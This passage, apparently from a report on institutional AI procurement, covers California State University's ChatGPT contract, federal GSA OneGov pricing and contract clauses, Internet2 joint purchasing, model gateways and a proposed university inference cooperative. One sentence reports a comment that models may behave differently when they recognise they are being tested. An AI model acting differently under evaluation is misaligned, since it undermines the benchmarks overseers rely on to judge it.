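The services also differ, since CSU's basic seat under the first contract restricted use of the better model far more than the standard version did. With the upgrade, a CSU seat would have cost $96 a year, 60% less than Davis's old price and a third less than its new one. This is the fairest comparison the published prices allow, and CSU's price is still low, as expected for a buyer of half a million seats.

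In November 2026 the University of California replaced campus-by-campus buying with a single systemwide agreement. It costs $1.2 million a year, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agreement runs for one year from 1 December, covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, and includes OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. If those numbers are right, the university pays about $2 per person a year, less than a tenth of what CSU pays. At Davis's price, $1.2 million would have bought only 8,300 seats.

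Such a low price probably comes with limits on use or separate charges for heavy users, and running AI models has also become cheaper. But these differences seem very unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap between two neighbouring public systems of similar size that bought from the same company six months apart.

### Who used it

Faculty and staff got their accounts first, and students followed in July 2025, according to an essay published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). By September, people had activated more than 140,000 accounts across the system. Chico State had just over 5,000 in August, according to its student newspaper, The Orion.

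CSU surveyed its students and employees that autumn, and 94,060 people replied. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) summarises the results.

| | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who replied | 80,626 | 6,085 | 7,349 |
| Use AI regularly | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Use ChatGPT | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Get AI tools through the university | About 25% | More than half | 68% |
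| Say AI has helped their learning or work | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Worry about AI's effect on job security | 82% | 78% | 74% |

About a sixth of students took part, and because they chose to do so, people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented. CSU warns against using the results to draw conclusions about individual campuses.

NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* reports that only about a quarter of the students who used ChatGPT were on the version CSU had paid for, while the vast majority used the free one. Students had only had their accounts for a few months, and the Cal State Student Association found that many did not know ChatGPT Edu was available to them.

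### Administrators, faculty and students disagree

Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, defends the purchase mainly on grounds of equality. He said in an LAist interview, *Why did the CSU spend millions on ChatGPT amid a budget crisis?*, that some students and staff were paying $20 a month for ChatGPT while others couldn't afford it, and that richer campuses had begun to negotiate their own deals. San Diego State's technology chief said on a podcast that the campus could see a "dramatic difference" between people with the paid version and people without it.

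This is a good argument for offering everyone the same tool, but a weaker defence of the one CSU bought if most students stay on the free version or if the message limits leave the paid version only slightly better. The survey also found that regular AI use varied by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups. The inequality was in which version people had, so the message limits matter a great deal.

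Many faculty members objected to the cost. CSU faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed, and $13 million is about 9% of that. In *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism*, San Francisco State professors Lincoln and Kenney (2026) also object to the environmental cost of data centres, OpenAI's military contracts and reports that ChatGPT has harmed users' mental health. They argue that CSU has no duty to distribute ChatGPT Edu equally because it was not designed for education and often gives wrong answers. This doesn't quite follow, since students without laptops are at a disadvantage even though laptops weren't designed for education either. Their complaint that CSU had no system-wide policy on using ChatGPT Edu in teaching or research is harder to answer.

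Other professors supported the deal. Zach Justus and Nik Janos of Chico State argued that students and staff would otherwise use free versions that protected their data less. Justus told NPR that leaving students to buy their own subscriptions would be "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources".

The faculty union, the California Faculty Association, filed an unfair practice charge because CSU had not negotiated with it over how the initiative would affect working conditions. CSU responded that using AI was voluntary and did not change anyone's terms of employment. CSU renewed the contract before the charge was decided.

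Students complained that CSU had not consulted them. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*, a reprinted CalMatters article, quotes a student association officer who learned of the first contract from a press release. The officer said students felt like "test rats" because they had access but no guidance. By April 2026 only 0.7% of students and 16% of faculty had completed CSU's voluntary training. Classroom rules vary, with 18% of faculty in the survey forbidding AI and 6% requiring it. In October 2026 students at San Diego State called on CSU to cancel the contract (Hyson 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

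Clark cites the majorities in the survey who said AI had helped them, while opponents cite the 65% of students who were sceptical about AI in education. The survey had no question about whether CSU should pay for ChatGPT, so it can't settle the dispute. CSU's AI advisory committee, which includes students, faculty and staff, unanimously recommended renewal. That is better evidence of consultation than CSU had for the first contract, though a committee's vote doesn't measure what half a million people want.

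### What half a million users were worth

CSU's price per user was the lowest LAist found when it requested public records from other American universities. Clark attributed this partly to an appeal to the sellers' sense of responsibility. CSU's negotiators told them that their high prices were widening the digital divide and that the system produces one in twenty American graduates, many from poorer families.

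OpenAI also had commercial reasons to agree. OpenAI (2025) announced the contract as the largest deployment of ChatGPT to date, and the students were potential customers. If 50,000 graduates eventually paid $20 a month for their own subscriptions, OpenAI would earn $12 million a year, almost as much as CSU pays. The free year after graduation serves as a long product trial, while also helping graduates who are looking for a job.

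CSU used its size to negotiate useful terms beyond the price. The 2025 contract overrode the standard terms that users click to accept and barred OpenAI from training its models on their conversations. CSU could stop paying if the state legislature did not provide the money. The contract did not renew automatically, and Clark said CSU had kept it to 18 months in case something better came along.

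It is less clear how hard CSU made OpenAI compete. Clark said that CSU had negotiated with several companies and chosen the cheapest. But an internal document that NPR obtained advised officials to justify the lack of bidding by describing OpenAI as "uniquely positioned" to meet CSU's needs. Another, from December 2024, called the partnership "a huge branding opp", and a seller can hold its price more easily when the buyer wants the publicity.

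CSU also seems to have been in a hurry. OpenAI's offer was due to expire on 31 January 2025, and the two signed on 17 January, promising to work out any further terms CSU needed over the next 60 days. Competitive bidding would have taken longer, but it would have made rivals quote for the same number of users with the same limits, and left a record that faculty and legislators could check.

CSU says that the next-cheapest supplier for the renewal asked for $8.00 per user a month, five times OpenAI's price. It does not name the supplier or describe the service. An upgraded ChatGPT seat also cost $8.00 under the first contract, so the other supplier may have been offering something better than CSU's basic seat. Without a record of both offers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the price difference was a discount.

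### Leaving in 2029

After 18 months, CSU was already reluctant to switch. It lists continuity as its second reason for renewing, after data privacy, because students and staff would have to "essentially start from scratch" with a new service. The three-year renewal gives them more time to build courses and office routines around ChatGPT.

The 2025 contract requires OpenAI, within 30 days of the contract's end, to let CSU's staff export the university's data, then destroy its own copies and certify that it has done so. If the renewal keeps this clause, CSU could save its records. However, SJSU tells individual users that they currently have no way to move their work out of ChatGPT Edu, and that what happens to their data when the contract ends in 2029 "has not been defined". If CSU left, lecturers would probably have to rebuild their custom chatbots even if they had saved the instructions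 and files.

CSU would therefore need to choose a successor well before June 2029, preferably by competitive bidding, and run both services for at least a term while people moved their work. It could make this easier now by asking lecturers to keep copies of their chatbots' instructions outside ChatGPT. CSU says it wants a long-term strategy with several suppliers, and some campuses already offer Google's and Microsoft's assistants, so it has better alternatives than a university leaving Elsevier. Students could also fall back on free ChatGPT, though this would let OpenAI keep many of its users after losing the contract.

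CSU can renegotiate before 2029 because the renewal lets it cancel each year with advance notice. The University of California's price gives it a strong reason to do so, and UC's contract expires in December 2027. If the two systems negotiated together, they could ask several companies to bid for a contract covering more than a million students and staff.

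## The US government's joint AI agreements

California State University pays OpenAI $1.60 a month for each seat. In August 2025 the US government got a far lower price from OpenAI, $1 a year for an entire federal agency. Anthropic matched the offer within a week, and Google then priced its Gemini models at 47 cents. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their $1 offers to the government with percentage discounts on per-token pricing.

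The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, negotiated these prices through OneGov, a programme it launched in April 2025. Agencies used to buy the same software under hundreds of separate contracts, often at different prices. GSA's *OneGov IT* explains that GSA now negotiates one price with each manufacturer, backed by more than $100 billion in annual federal technology spending. Each agency then decides whether to order, so GSA can offer a seller access to the whole government but can't promise any sales. Federal rules still require agencies to obtain quotes before they order.

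### From a dollar to half price

Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* reports that OpenAI's first offer included its leading models and that the company promised not to train on what federal employees typed. GSA (2025) announced the price as $1 per agency but later listed it as $1 per user. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

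OpenAI's and Anthropic's offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI's new discount started the next day. Anthropic kept its old price for another month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*) and then announced its own discount. Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

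The table shows the offers in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that it updated on 25 November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the name GSA now uses for AI.)

| Supplier | Product | Price | Ends | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
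| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Neither token discount requires a minimum purchase. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI also dropped its standard fee of $15 per user per month for eligible governments.

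### Can a public library buy at these prices?

GSA's price list offers the OpenAI and Anthropic discounts to state and local governments but doesn't mention libraries. Federal law lets state and local governments and their "instrumentalities" buy technology through GSA's contracts, and it names school districts and universities as examples. A library that is a city department or a tax-funded district should therefore qualify. Eligibility is less clear for libraries run by private nonprofits, as in New York City, and for nonprofit consortia.

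An eligible library might still be able to buy accounts only for its staff. OpenAI and GSA both describe their agreement as a way to give public servants better tools, and OpenAI estimates that it could reach 23 million people, which is the size of the country's public-sector workforce. Nothing in the published terms suggests that a library could give accounts to its cardholders. A library that wants to do so should first get written permission from GSA and the supplier.

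Cost would also be a problem. If a city library's 50,000 cardholders each asked OpenAI's strongest model one short question a day, the library would owe about $510,000 a year, even at half price. That is roughly what all of Rhode Island's public libraries spent on e-books and audiobooks in 2025.

### Why a discount doesn't cap the bill

An agency whose 10,000 employees each asked Claude Fable 5.2 ten short questions every working day would ask 25 million questions a year. At the list price of about 5.6 cents each, they would cost $1.4 million. Anthropic's 40% discount would lower the bill to $840,000.

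The next year, a tenth of the staff also start giving the model one long task a day, such as rewriting old software. Fable averaged $6.72 per task in a demanding software test, so the agency's costs might look like this.

| Annual use | List price | With 40% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million short questions | $1.40 million | $0.84 million |
| 250,000 long tasks | $1.68 million | $1.01 million |
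| Total | $3.08 million | $1.85 million |

The agency still gets 40% off, but its bill has more than doubled, and a tenth of its staff account for over half of the total. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warns that a few heavy users can drive up costs in this way. Gartner, another research firm, says customers also struggle to predict their bills because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count tokens.

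The supplier also sets the list price to which the discount applies. If Anthropic doubled its rates, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon, a government customer with a 40% discount would pay 20% more than today's list price. List prices have also fallen, and customers with a percentage discount benefit from those cuts too.

GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. A limit caps the bill, but once an agency reaches it, staff have to stop or switch to a cheaper model. Token billing is still a good deal for an agency that uses little AI, because it doesn't pay for idle seats, which California State University has many of.

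### How much did the government save?

GSA's deputy administrator put OneGov's total savings at $800 million in March 2026 and at more than $1 billion a few months later, according to MeriTalk. In September GSA claimed about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

GSA did not explain the calculation in its announcement, but $1.4 billion works out at $400 per employee, or about $33 a month. That is a plausible list price for a business subscription, so GSA may have counted a full-price subscription for everyone who could have used the tools. Agencies would not have bought that many. OpenAI, probably the most popular of the suppliers, counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government. Much of GSA's figure, like the $1 billion that Virginia's library consortium says it has avoided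 spending, is the value of extra access rather than money that would otherwise have been spent.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says the discounts in the company's new agreement should save the government $1 billion, which means Anthropic expects large sales. If the savings are 40% of the list price, the list price is $2.5 billion and the government will pay Anthropic the other $1.5 billion by January 2029.

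### The protest against the dollar price

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI services to organisations, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 15 August 2025, and later filed a third against Google's. It argued that a $1 unlimited licence was not a normal commercial price, that agencies would become locked in, and that rivals could not compete afterwards. It also claimed that the products did not meet federal security requirements. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the one-year deals gave agencies "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five".

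Ask Sage had an obvious interest in stopping a competitor from selling at a dollar, but the question about year two was a good one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, never answered it. GSA had changed a price in an existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller for products from more than 300 companies, rather than signing new contracts with the AI companies. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the decision on OpenAI's price, explains that GAO does not normally review such changes unless they go beyond the scope of the original contract. Even then, only an actual or potential bidder can ask for a review, and Ask Sage was one of Carahsoft's suppliers.

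GAO dismissed the complaint about Anthropic on the same grounds. A seller can therefore offer a price far below cost through an existing reseller, and rivals hurt by that price may be unable to get GAO to examine it.

### Introductory pricing or buyer power?

The dollar offers were introductory prices. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long procurement. Her colleague Birgit Smeltzer said in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Anthropic reports that use of Claude in civilian federal agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, so its trial price succeeded in attracting users.

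Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, warned in March 2026 that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". She thought the main problem with switching would be the disruption to staff who had built their work around one product. According to Carahsoft's page for Google's offer, customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and nobody outside the negotiations seemed to know the price at the time.

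The renewals were better than this warning suggested. OpenAI halved its token prices for more than two years, dropped its monthly fee and opened the offer to thousands of smaller governments. It also promised GSA "most-favored pricing protections", usage data and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post summarising GSA's page. These are useful terms that a single small agency would have been unlikely to get. The price is hard to judge because we don't know what OpenAI's largest private customers pay.

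GSA's bargaining power seems to come mostly from competition. An agency that finds ChatGPT too expensive can still get Gemini for 47 cents or Grok for 42 cents. If Google and xAI raise their prices sharply when those offers end in early 2027, agencies will lose their cheapest alternatives, and OpenAI's 50% discount will look less generous. Competition hasn't made the companies match each other's discounts exactly, since Anthropic announced 40% off several weeks after OpenAI announced 50%.

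A most-favoured price, which usually means that no comparable customer pays less, could also hurt other buyers. If OpenAI gave a library consortium 60% off, it might have to offer the federal government the same discount. That would cost OpenAI much more than the consortium's business is worth, so it might refuse the consortium the discount. The risk depends on which customers count as comparable, and a consortium should ask about this early in negotiations.

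### The contract clause

GSA also tried to standardise the conditions under which the government buys AI. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), its first draft of a contract clause, would have overridden suppliers' own terms where the two conflicted. After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version in June. The table compares the two drafts. Its description of the second draft is based on law firm summaries by Alston & Bird (2026) and in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

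| Subject | First draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless they are incidental or part of a common commercial product |
| Data use | The government owns its prompts and the answers, and suppliers may not train on them or use them for business decisions | Largely unchanged |
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose", with no refusals based on a supplier's own policies | Only the purposes in the contract, using commercially available features |
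| Disclosure | Every AI system used, with documentation on request | Documentation, but no source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Portability | Export of all data, complete enough to rebuild it in another system | Export in open or standard formats |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Suppliers must use American-controlled models as much as possible |

The first draft had ambitious provisions for auditing models and preventing lock-in. The government could have tested a model at any time with its own benchmarks, without showing them to the supplier. Suppliers would have had to try to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. Staff could have exported their conversation histories, uploaded files and custom knowledge bases, which would have made leaving a supplier much easier than it is for users of California State University's ChatGPT accounts. When a contract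 ended, the supplier would have had to delete the government's data and certify the deletion in writing.

### What industry said in July

GSA held a public hearing on the June draft on 14 July. Palantir, a data company with many government contracts, objected that the clause rewrote commercial licences and departed from normal commercial practice. The draft required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing a model, and seven days' notice of changes that increased bias or weakened safeguards. Palantir's lawyer called these periods "unworkable" for online software and warned that if developers rejected GSA's terms, agencies might have to buy the best models without going through GSA, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026).

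The threat to go around GSA is serious for any consortium with opt-in agreements, and Smeltzer has said that some agencies already used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts. The objection to the notice periods is weaker. An agency that relies on a model to process benefit claims needs to know before the model's behaviour changes, even though AI companies update their products often.

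Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, wanted GSA to put the duties on whoever runs a model and handles the data, not on the model's developer. This was a good point, because a contractor that downloads an open-weight model usually has no contract with the developer and cannot impose duties on it. A clause requiring contractors to do so could leave agencies with only closed models, and a library consortium that copied it would lose one of its own fallback options.

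Other speakers said the draft's demand for "unbiased" AI was too vague to measure. Other criticisms were that the draft's safeguards might be too weak. Tillipman pointed out that a supplier banned from training on government data could still learn a lot from how an agency uses the product. Alston & Bird's summary also includes a comment that models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which would make the government's benchmarks less informative.

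GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that does not have to wait for formal rulemaking. The clause included some of the changes industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

### Pressing a supplier on how its models may be used

The ban on refusals in GSA's first draft was related to an existing dispute. AI companies forbid some uses of their models, including legal ones that a government may want. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic over such restrictions. The two were still in court in late October, when Wilkinson reported that the company's relations with other parts of the government appeared solid. GSA announced its new agreement with Anthropic that week.

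GSA's draft clause would have settled this kind of dispute in the buyer's favour in every contract that included it. A supplier would not have had to retrain its model, but it could not have let the model refuse a lawful request because of company policy. GSA had dropped the broad licence by June, so even a buyer this large could not dictate all its terms.

It's debatable whether a government should have this power. Elected officials are more accountable than a company's executives, and a supplier's private rules can obstruct legitimate public work. But those rules may also prevent harmful uses that the law doesn't yet cover. A government that can punish one supplier for its policies can also frighten other suppliers into dropping theirs.

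A library consortium has no bargaining power comparable to the federal government's. If Anthropic's savings estimate is right, its government sales will average more than $600 million a year. California State University, with half a million users, pays OpenAI $13 million. The government can also write its demands into purchasing rules that apply to many suppliers at once, and a federal blacklisting could scare away a company's other customers. Libraries can only decline to buy, and the lost revenue would matter little to an AI company.

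GSA says its agreement with OpenAI incorporates GSA's AI terms and conditions, so a consortium could still ask OpenAI for the same terms. OpenAI might refuse such a small customer, but it would find it hard to argue that the terms were impractical.

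## University networks, model gateways and shared hosting

Internet2, a nonprofit that runs a high-speed research network for American universities, also buys software for them jointly. The main benefit of its purchasing programme, NET+, is that a few universities review a product and negotiate a contract, and hundreds of others can then sign it without repeating the work. NET+ can't put pressure on a supplier the way the federal government can.

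NET+ had 381 customers in 2021, according to its head, Sean O'Brien (Grush, 2021, *Do It Once, Do It Well, Serve Many*). By July 2025 it had more than 650 (Frank, 2025, *Internet2 Launches NET+ Portkey AI Gateway Service for Research and Education Community*). Its contracts are opt-in, so Internet2 can offer a supplier many potential customers but no guaranteed sales. Internet2 also supports more than 80,000 local institutions, such as schools and libraries, through state and regional networks (Internet2, 2025). A public library would still have to ask whether it could use a contract that universities had negotiated for themselves.

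### Reviewing a product once

A NET+ purchase starts with several universities that have the same problem. In 2025 they wanted a way to manage access to AI models from many companies. After asking suppliers for information, they chose to evaluate a model gateway from Portkey, a young software company. New York University (NYU), which used Portkey itself, sponsored the product. Frank and Gyenis (2025), in *New NET+ Service Evaluations for 3 AI Services*, describe what happens next:

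1. Universities assess how the product is built, how secure it is and how well it works with campus systems.
2. They check that it complies with privacy law and accessibility standards. The supplier completes a security questionnaire designed for higher education and documents how well people with disabilities can use the product.
3. Internet2 and the universities negotiate terms and prices.
4. Internet2 adds the product to its catalogue, with documents that other universities can reuse.

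Seven universities shared the work on Portkey. According to Internet2's project page, NYU and the University of Washington tested accessibility, and an outside consultant reviewed the security documents. Both universities also worked on the contract, as did Princeton and Lehigh. Internet2 announced the evaluation in March 2025 and launched the service in July.

*Catching Up on the Cloud* (O'Brien, 2026) cites an analysis in which graduate students at Indiana University found that NET+ evaluations had saved an average of 500 staff hours per institution. The programme has an interest in a high figure, but several participants in Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart's roundtables also said they had too few people to review contracts and security, which held up AI projects for a long time. Clifford Lynch, who led the discussions, said universities agreed less about AI than about almost any new technology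 he had seen. That disagreement makes joint buying harder, since a shared review helps only universities that want the same product.

NET+ customers also negotiate with suppliers after a service launches. When Docusign announced a major redesign of its electronic signature software, a group of them gained about three extra months to prepare, according to Internet2. The concession is an encouraging precedent for universities that want time to prepare before an AI company withdraws a model, given that a lawyer for Palantir had told the federal government that 30 days' notice of changes to AI products was unworkable.

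Consortium purchasing does less to make prices transparent. Internet2 advertises "community-negotiated pricing" for Portkey, but its launch announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge the discount.

### The long evaluation of Claude

A gateway lets a university reach AI models, but someone still has to negotiate with the companies that sell them. In April 2025 Internet2 (2025) announced that Anthropic had joined as an industry member and that the two planned a NET+ evaluation of Claude for Education, a new version of Claude for universities. The evaluation had begun by the end of January 2026, according to O'Brien's winter issue of *Catching Up on the Cloud*. Internet2 listed it as active at that time, along with evaluations of two other products that had begun in March 2025. Internet2 does not appear to have announced a result for Claude by early December 2026.

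The delay could mean that the two sides disagree about terms, or only that the work is slow. Anthropic also had less reason to hurry than Portkey. A small company gains a lot from a contract that hundreds of universities can sign, whereas Anthropic could already sell to them directly. Northeastern University, Champlain College and the London School of Economics already had campus-wide access to Claude when Internet2 announced its plan. California State University and the University of California signed their own contracts with OpenAI, which left NET+ with fewer large customers to offer other vendors.

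A slow review is a bigger problem for AI than for signature software. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A contract can cover future models, but a university can't test their accessibility or behaviour in advance. NET+ would do better to agree on the legal terms once and repeat a shorter technical check whenever the model changes.

European universities have similar networks, including Jisc in Britain, SURF in the Netherlands and DFN in Germany. Jisc negotiates licences for AI tools as well as journals. GÉANT (2026), the association of these networks, lists AI services from its members. One is an "AI Hub" that sits between applications and models, and another, eduGenAI, supports safe use of AI in teaching. These services look more like shared infrastructure than bulk purchases like California State University's.

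### One question's journey through a gateway

Universities often started using cloud computing when a department opened an account or a researcher paid with a purchasing card, and the central IT office then spent years sorting out the accounts and their security. O'Brien (2026) argues in *Cloud Compass* that AI is following the same pattern, and that universities should set up a gateway before they commit to particular models. O'Brien runs a programme that sells gateways, but the reasoning is sound, because no model stays the best for long and a university will always need to control who uses AI and what it costs.

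Fontys ICT, a Dutch university's IT school, built its system in three layers, according to Portkey's *How Fontys ICT built an institutional AI platform with a gateway architecture*. Users sign in to a chat page, which sends their questions through a gateway to a model. Some models run in Microsoft's European data centres and others on Fontys's own machines.

Suppose a biology student at a university with a similar system wants help with a statistics problem.

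1. The student signs in with a university account, chooses Claude Fable 5.2 and types the question. The chat page adds the earlier part of the conversation, because the model does not remember it.
2. The gateway looks up which models the student may use. A university could open Fable to everyone or reserve it for final-year projects and research.
3. The gateway checks the biology department's remaining budget and applies the university's filters, which might block a question containing patient records.
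4. It converts the request into the format that Anthropic's service expects and sends it with the university's access key. Anthropic does not need the student's name.
5. Fable generates an answer. If Anthropic's service is down, the gateway can send the question to another company's model.
6. The gateway records the cost, about 5.6 cents for a short question, and charges it to the department. The answer then appears on the chat page, which saves the conversation.

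A public library could use the same arrangement, with a library card or a kiosk in place of the university account. It might not have to buy a gateway, since some of the universities at Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart's roundtables used free software such as Open WebUI and LiteLLM. One added its own accounting system to track costs.

Fontys tested its system for six months with 300 users. Portkey concludes that the approach can work for a whole institution, but the trial was small and Portkey was selling the gateway.

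Promoters of gateways seldom stress that they usually connect to services that bill by the token, so a university can't use one to share out cheap seats. California State University pays $1.60 a month for a ChatGPT seat, and the same amount would buy only 28 short questions to Fable at per-token prices. A gateway is cheaper if most people rarely use AI, and it lets the university change suppliers quickly, but the university's bill is no longer fixed.

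### Which switching costs remain

The table compares two universities that want to switch AI suppliers. The first gave its users its current supplier's chat service, and the second has a gateway and its own chat page.

| What has to move | Supplier's chat service | Gateway and own chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | Set up again | Stay the same |
| Stored conversations | Export them, if the supplier allows it | Stay where they are |
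| Campus software that uses a model | Rewrite the connection | Change a setting, then test |
| Custom assistants | Rebuild | Keep the instructions, but test them and replace any features only the old supplier had |
| Staff and student habits | Learn a new service and a new model | Learn a new model |

In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach describes a switch of the second kind. Dubach kept a familiar routine in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the same tools and settings, but used a routing service to send requests to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi felt very slow at first, although published measurements indicated otherwise.

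Instructions that make one model tutor patiently may make another give away the answer, and someone has to find such problems before a whole university changes models. Lecturers will also have learned which mistakes to expect from the old model, and a gateway can't transfer that experience. A gateway also does little for a university that has already paid for three years of seats.

The chat page matters as much as the gateway. California State University's staff have built their chatbots inside ChatGPT, and adding a gateway now would not move those chatbots elsewhere. If the university had offered its own chat page from the start, it could change suppliers in 2029 with much less disruption.

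The gateway itself can lock a university in, because it holds the university's budgets, permissions and records. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026), a large security company, completed its purchase of Portkey, ten months after Internet2 launched the Portkey contract. Internet2 still listed Portkey in late November, and on 1 December it announced a second gateway, from TrueFoundry. Universities are safer with two suppliers, whatever Internet2's reason for adding the second. A university could also run Portkey's open-source version itself if the new owner raised prices.

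Microsoft now sells a gateway that covers other companies' models as well as its own. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that the first 10,000 requests a month are free and that paid billing starts in January 2027. A university of 20,000 would use up the free allowance if each student asked one question every two months. Microsoft also sells access to AI models, so a university that relied on its gateway would depend on one supplier to be able to switch to another.

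### A cooperative owned by universities

A gateway makes it easier for a university to change suppliers, but the university still needs suppliers worth changing to. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Nathan Schneider proposes that universities create their own supplier, run as a cooperative. ("Inference" means using a trained model to answer questions.) The cooperative would run open-weight models to avoid the enormous cost of training.

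The universities that paid for the service would own it as a cooperative and elect its board, which would hire managers and include student representatives from the start. Schneider expects the cooperative to be a nonprofit that charges only what the service costs. The closest parallel Schneider knows is OCLC, a cooperative that provides shared services to libraries, though Schneider thinks its governance "leaves much to be desired".

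The cooperative would offer a range of models and could automatically send each question to the least resource-intensive one that can answer it well. It would also provide a chat page, AI agents and connections for campus software. Each university could choose its own models and instructions, for example telling a model to teach students the steps of a solution before giving the result. Users could take their data elsewhere because the whole system would use open-source software.

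At first the cooperative would rent computers from a cloud company, so its costs would grow with use. It could buy its own data centres once enough universities had joined and demand was predictable. Universities could also share their spare machines. American universities already pool computers in the National Research Platform. Internet2 and the technology company Cisco added AI capacity to it in September (Internet2, 2026).

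Liability is a serious problem for the plan. A model can give dangerous medical advice or encourage a distressed student to self-harm, and no operator can fully prevent this. A university that buys ChatGPT can at least try to hold OpenAI responsible, but a cooperative would have no such company. Schneider suggests limiting access to approved uses, much as universities review research on human subjects. That would reduce the risk, but it would also block the casual questions most students use AI for, and many would presumably go back to free ChatGPT. Schneider also considers leaving liability with an outside company, but calls this "merely a delegation of accountability".

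The cooperative could protect privacy by running its models so that even its administrators could not read conversations. But some universities may want to read them to investigate cheating, and Schneider suggests that researchers could apply, perhaps for a fee, to study anonymised ones. Such fees would give the cooperative a reason to keep more data than its users might like.

### What shared hosting might cost

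Schneider used AI tools to build financial models in which the cooperative costs no more per user than recent university contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, but "cannot fully stand behind" the results. The calculation below is also only an illustration, meant to show which assumptions matter most.

Suppose the member universities have 400,000 students and staff, and half of them ask five short questions on each of 200 teaching days. That makes a million questions a day and 200 million a year. If 18% of each day's questions arrive in the busiest hour, the cooperative must answer 50 a second. Assume one rented server can handle five a second and costs $40 an hour. The cooperative then needs ten servers, and it rents two more as spares.

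Renting twelve servers all year costs $4.2 million. Fifteen staff at $160,000 each add $2.4 million, and security, user support and insurance add another $1.4 million. The total is $8 million, or $20 per person and 4 cents per question.

The table below compares the alternatives on the same questions, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The last row assumes that an outside company would charge 30% of Fable 5.2's price. That percentage comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 at 30% of its price.

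| Option | Cost per question | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra at list price | 5.6 cents | $11.2 million |
| Cooperative, servers rented all year | 4.0 cents | $8.0 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon at list price | 2.8 cents | $5.6 million |
| Cooperative, servers rented for 15 hours each teaching day | 2.6 cents | $5.2 million |
| Open-weight model run by an outside company | 1.7 cents | $3.4 million |

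The cost estimates for the commercial options look slightly low, because they leave out the gateway and support staff the universities would still need. Even so, paying an outside company to run an open-weight model would probably cost less than the cooperative. This fits the experience of universities at Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart's roundtables.

Most of the difference comes from idle machines. Servers that can handle the busiest hour of a teaching day would run at about 11% of their capacity over the year. A commercial host can fill the quiet hours with customers in other time zones. The cooperative saves $2.8 million by renting servers only when students need them, and would lose that saving if it bought the machines. Owning them makes sense only if researchers have enough long jobs to run at night and during vacations.

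Schneider's estimate looks plausible compared with California State University's contract, but much too optimistic compared with the University of California's, which costs about $2. California State's costs about $19 a year per seat, or $24 per student and staff member, because the university bought more seats than it has people. Long tasks would also change the calculation, because a few hundred enthusiastic programmers could use all of the cooperative's server capacity, so it would need usage limits too.

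### How far behind are open-weight models?

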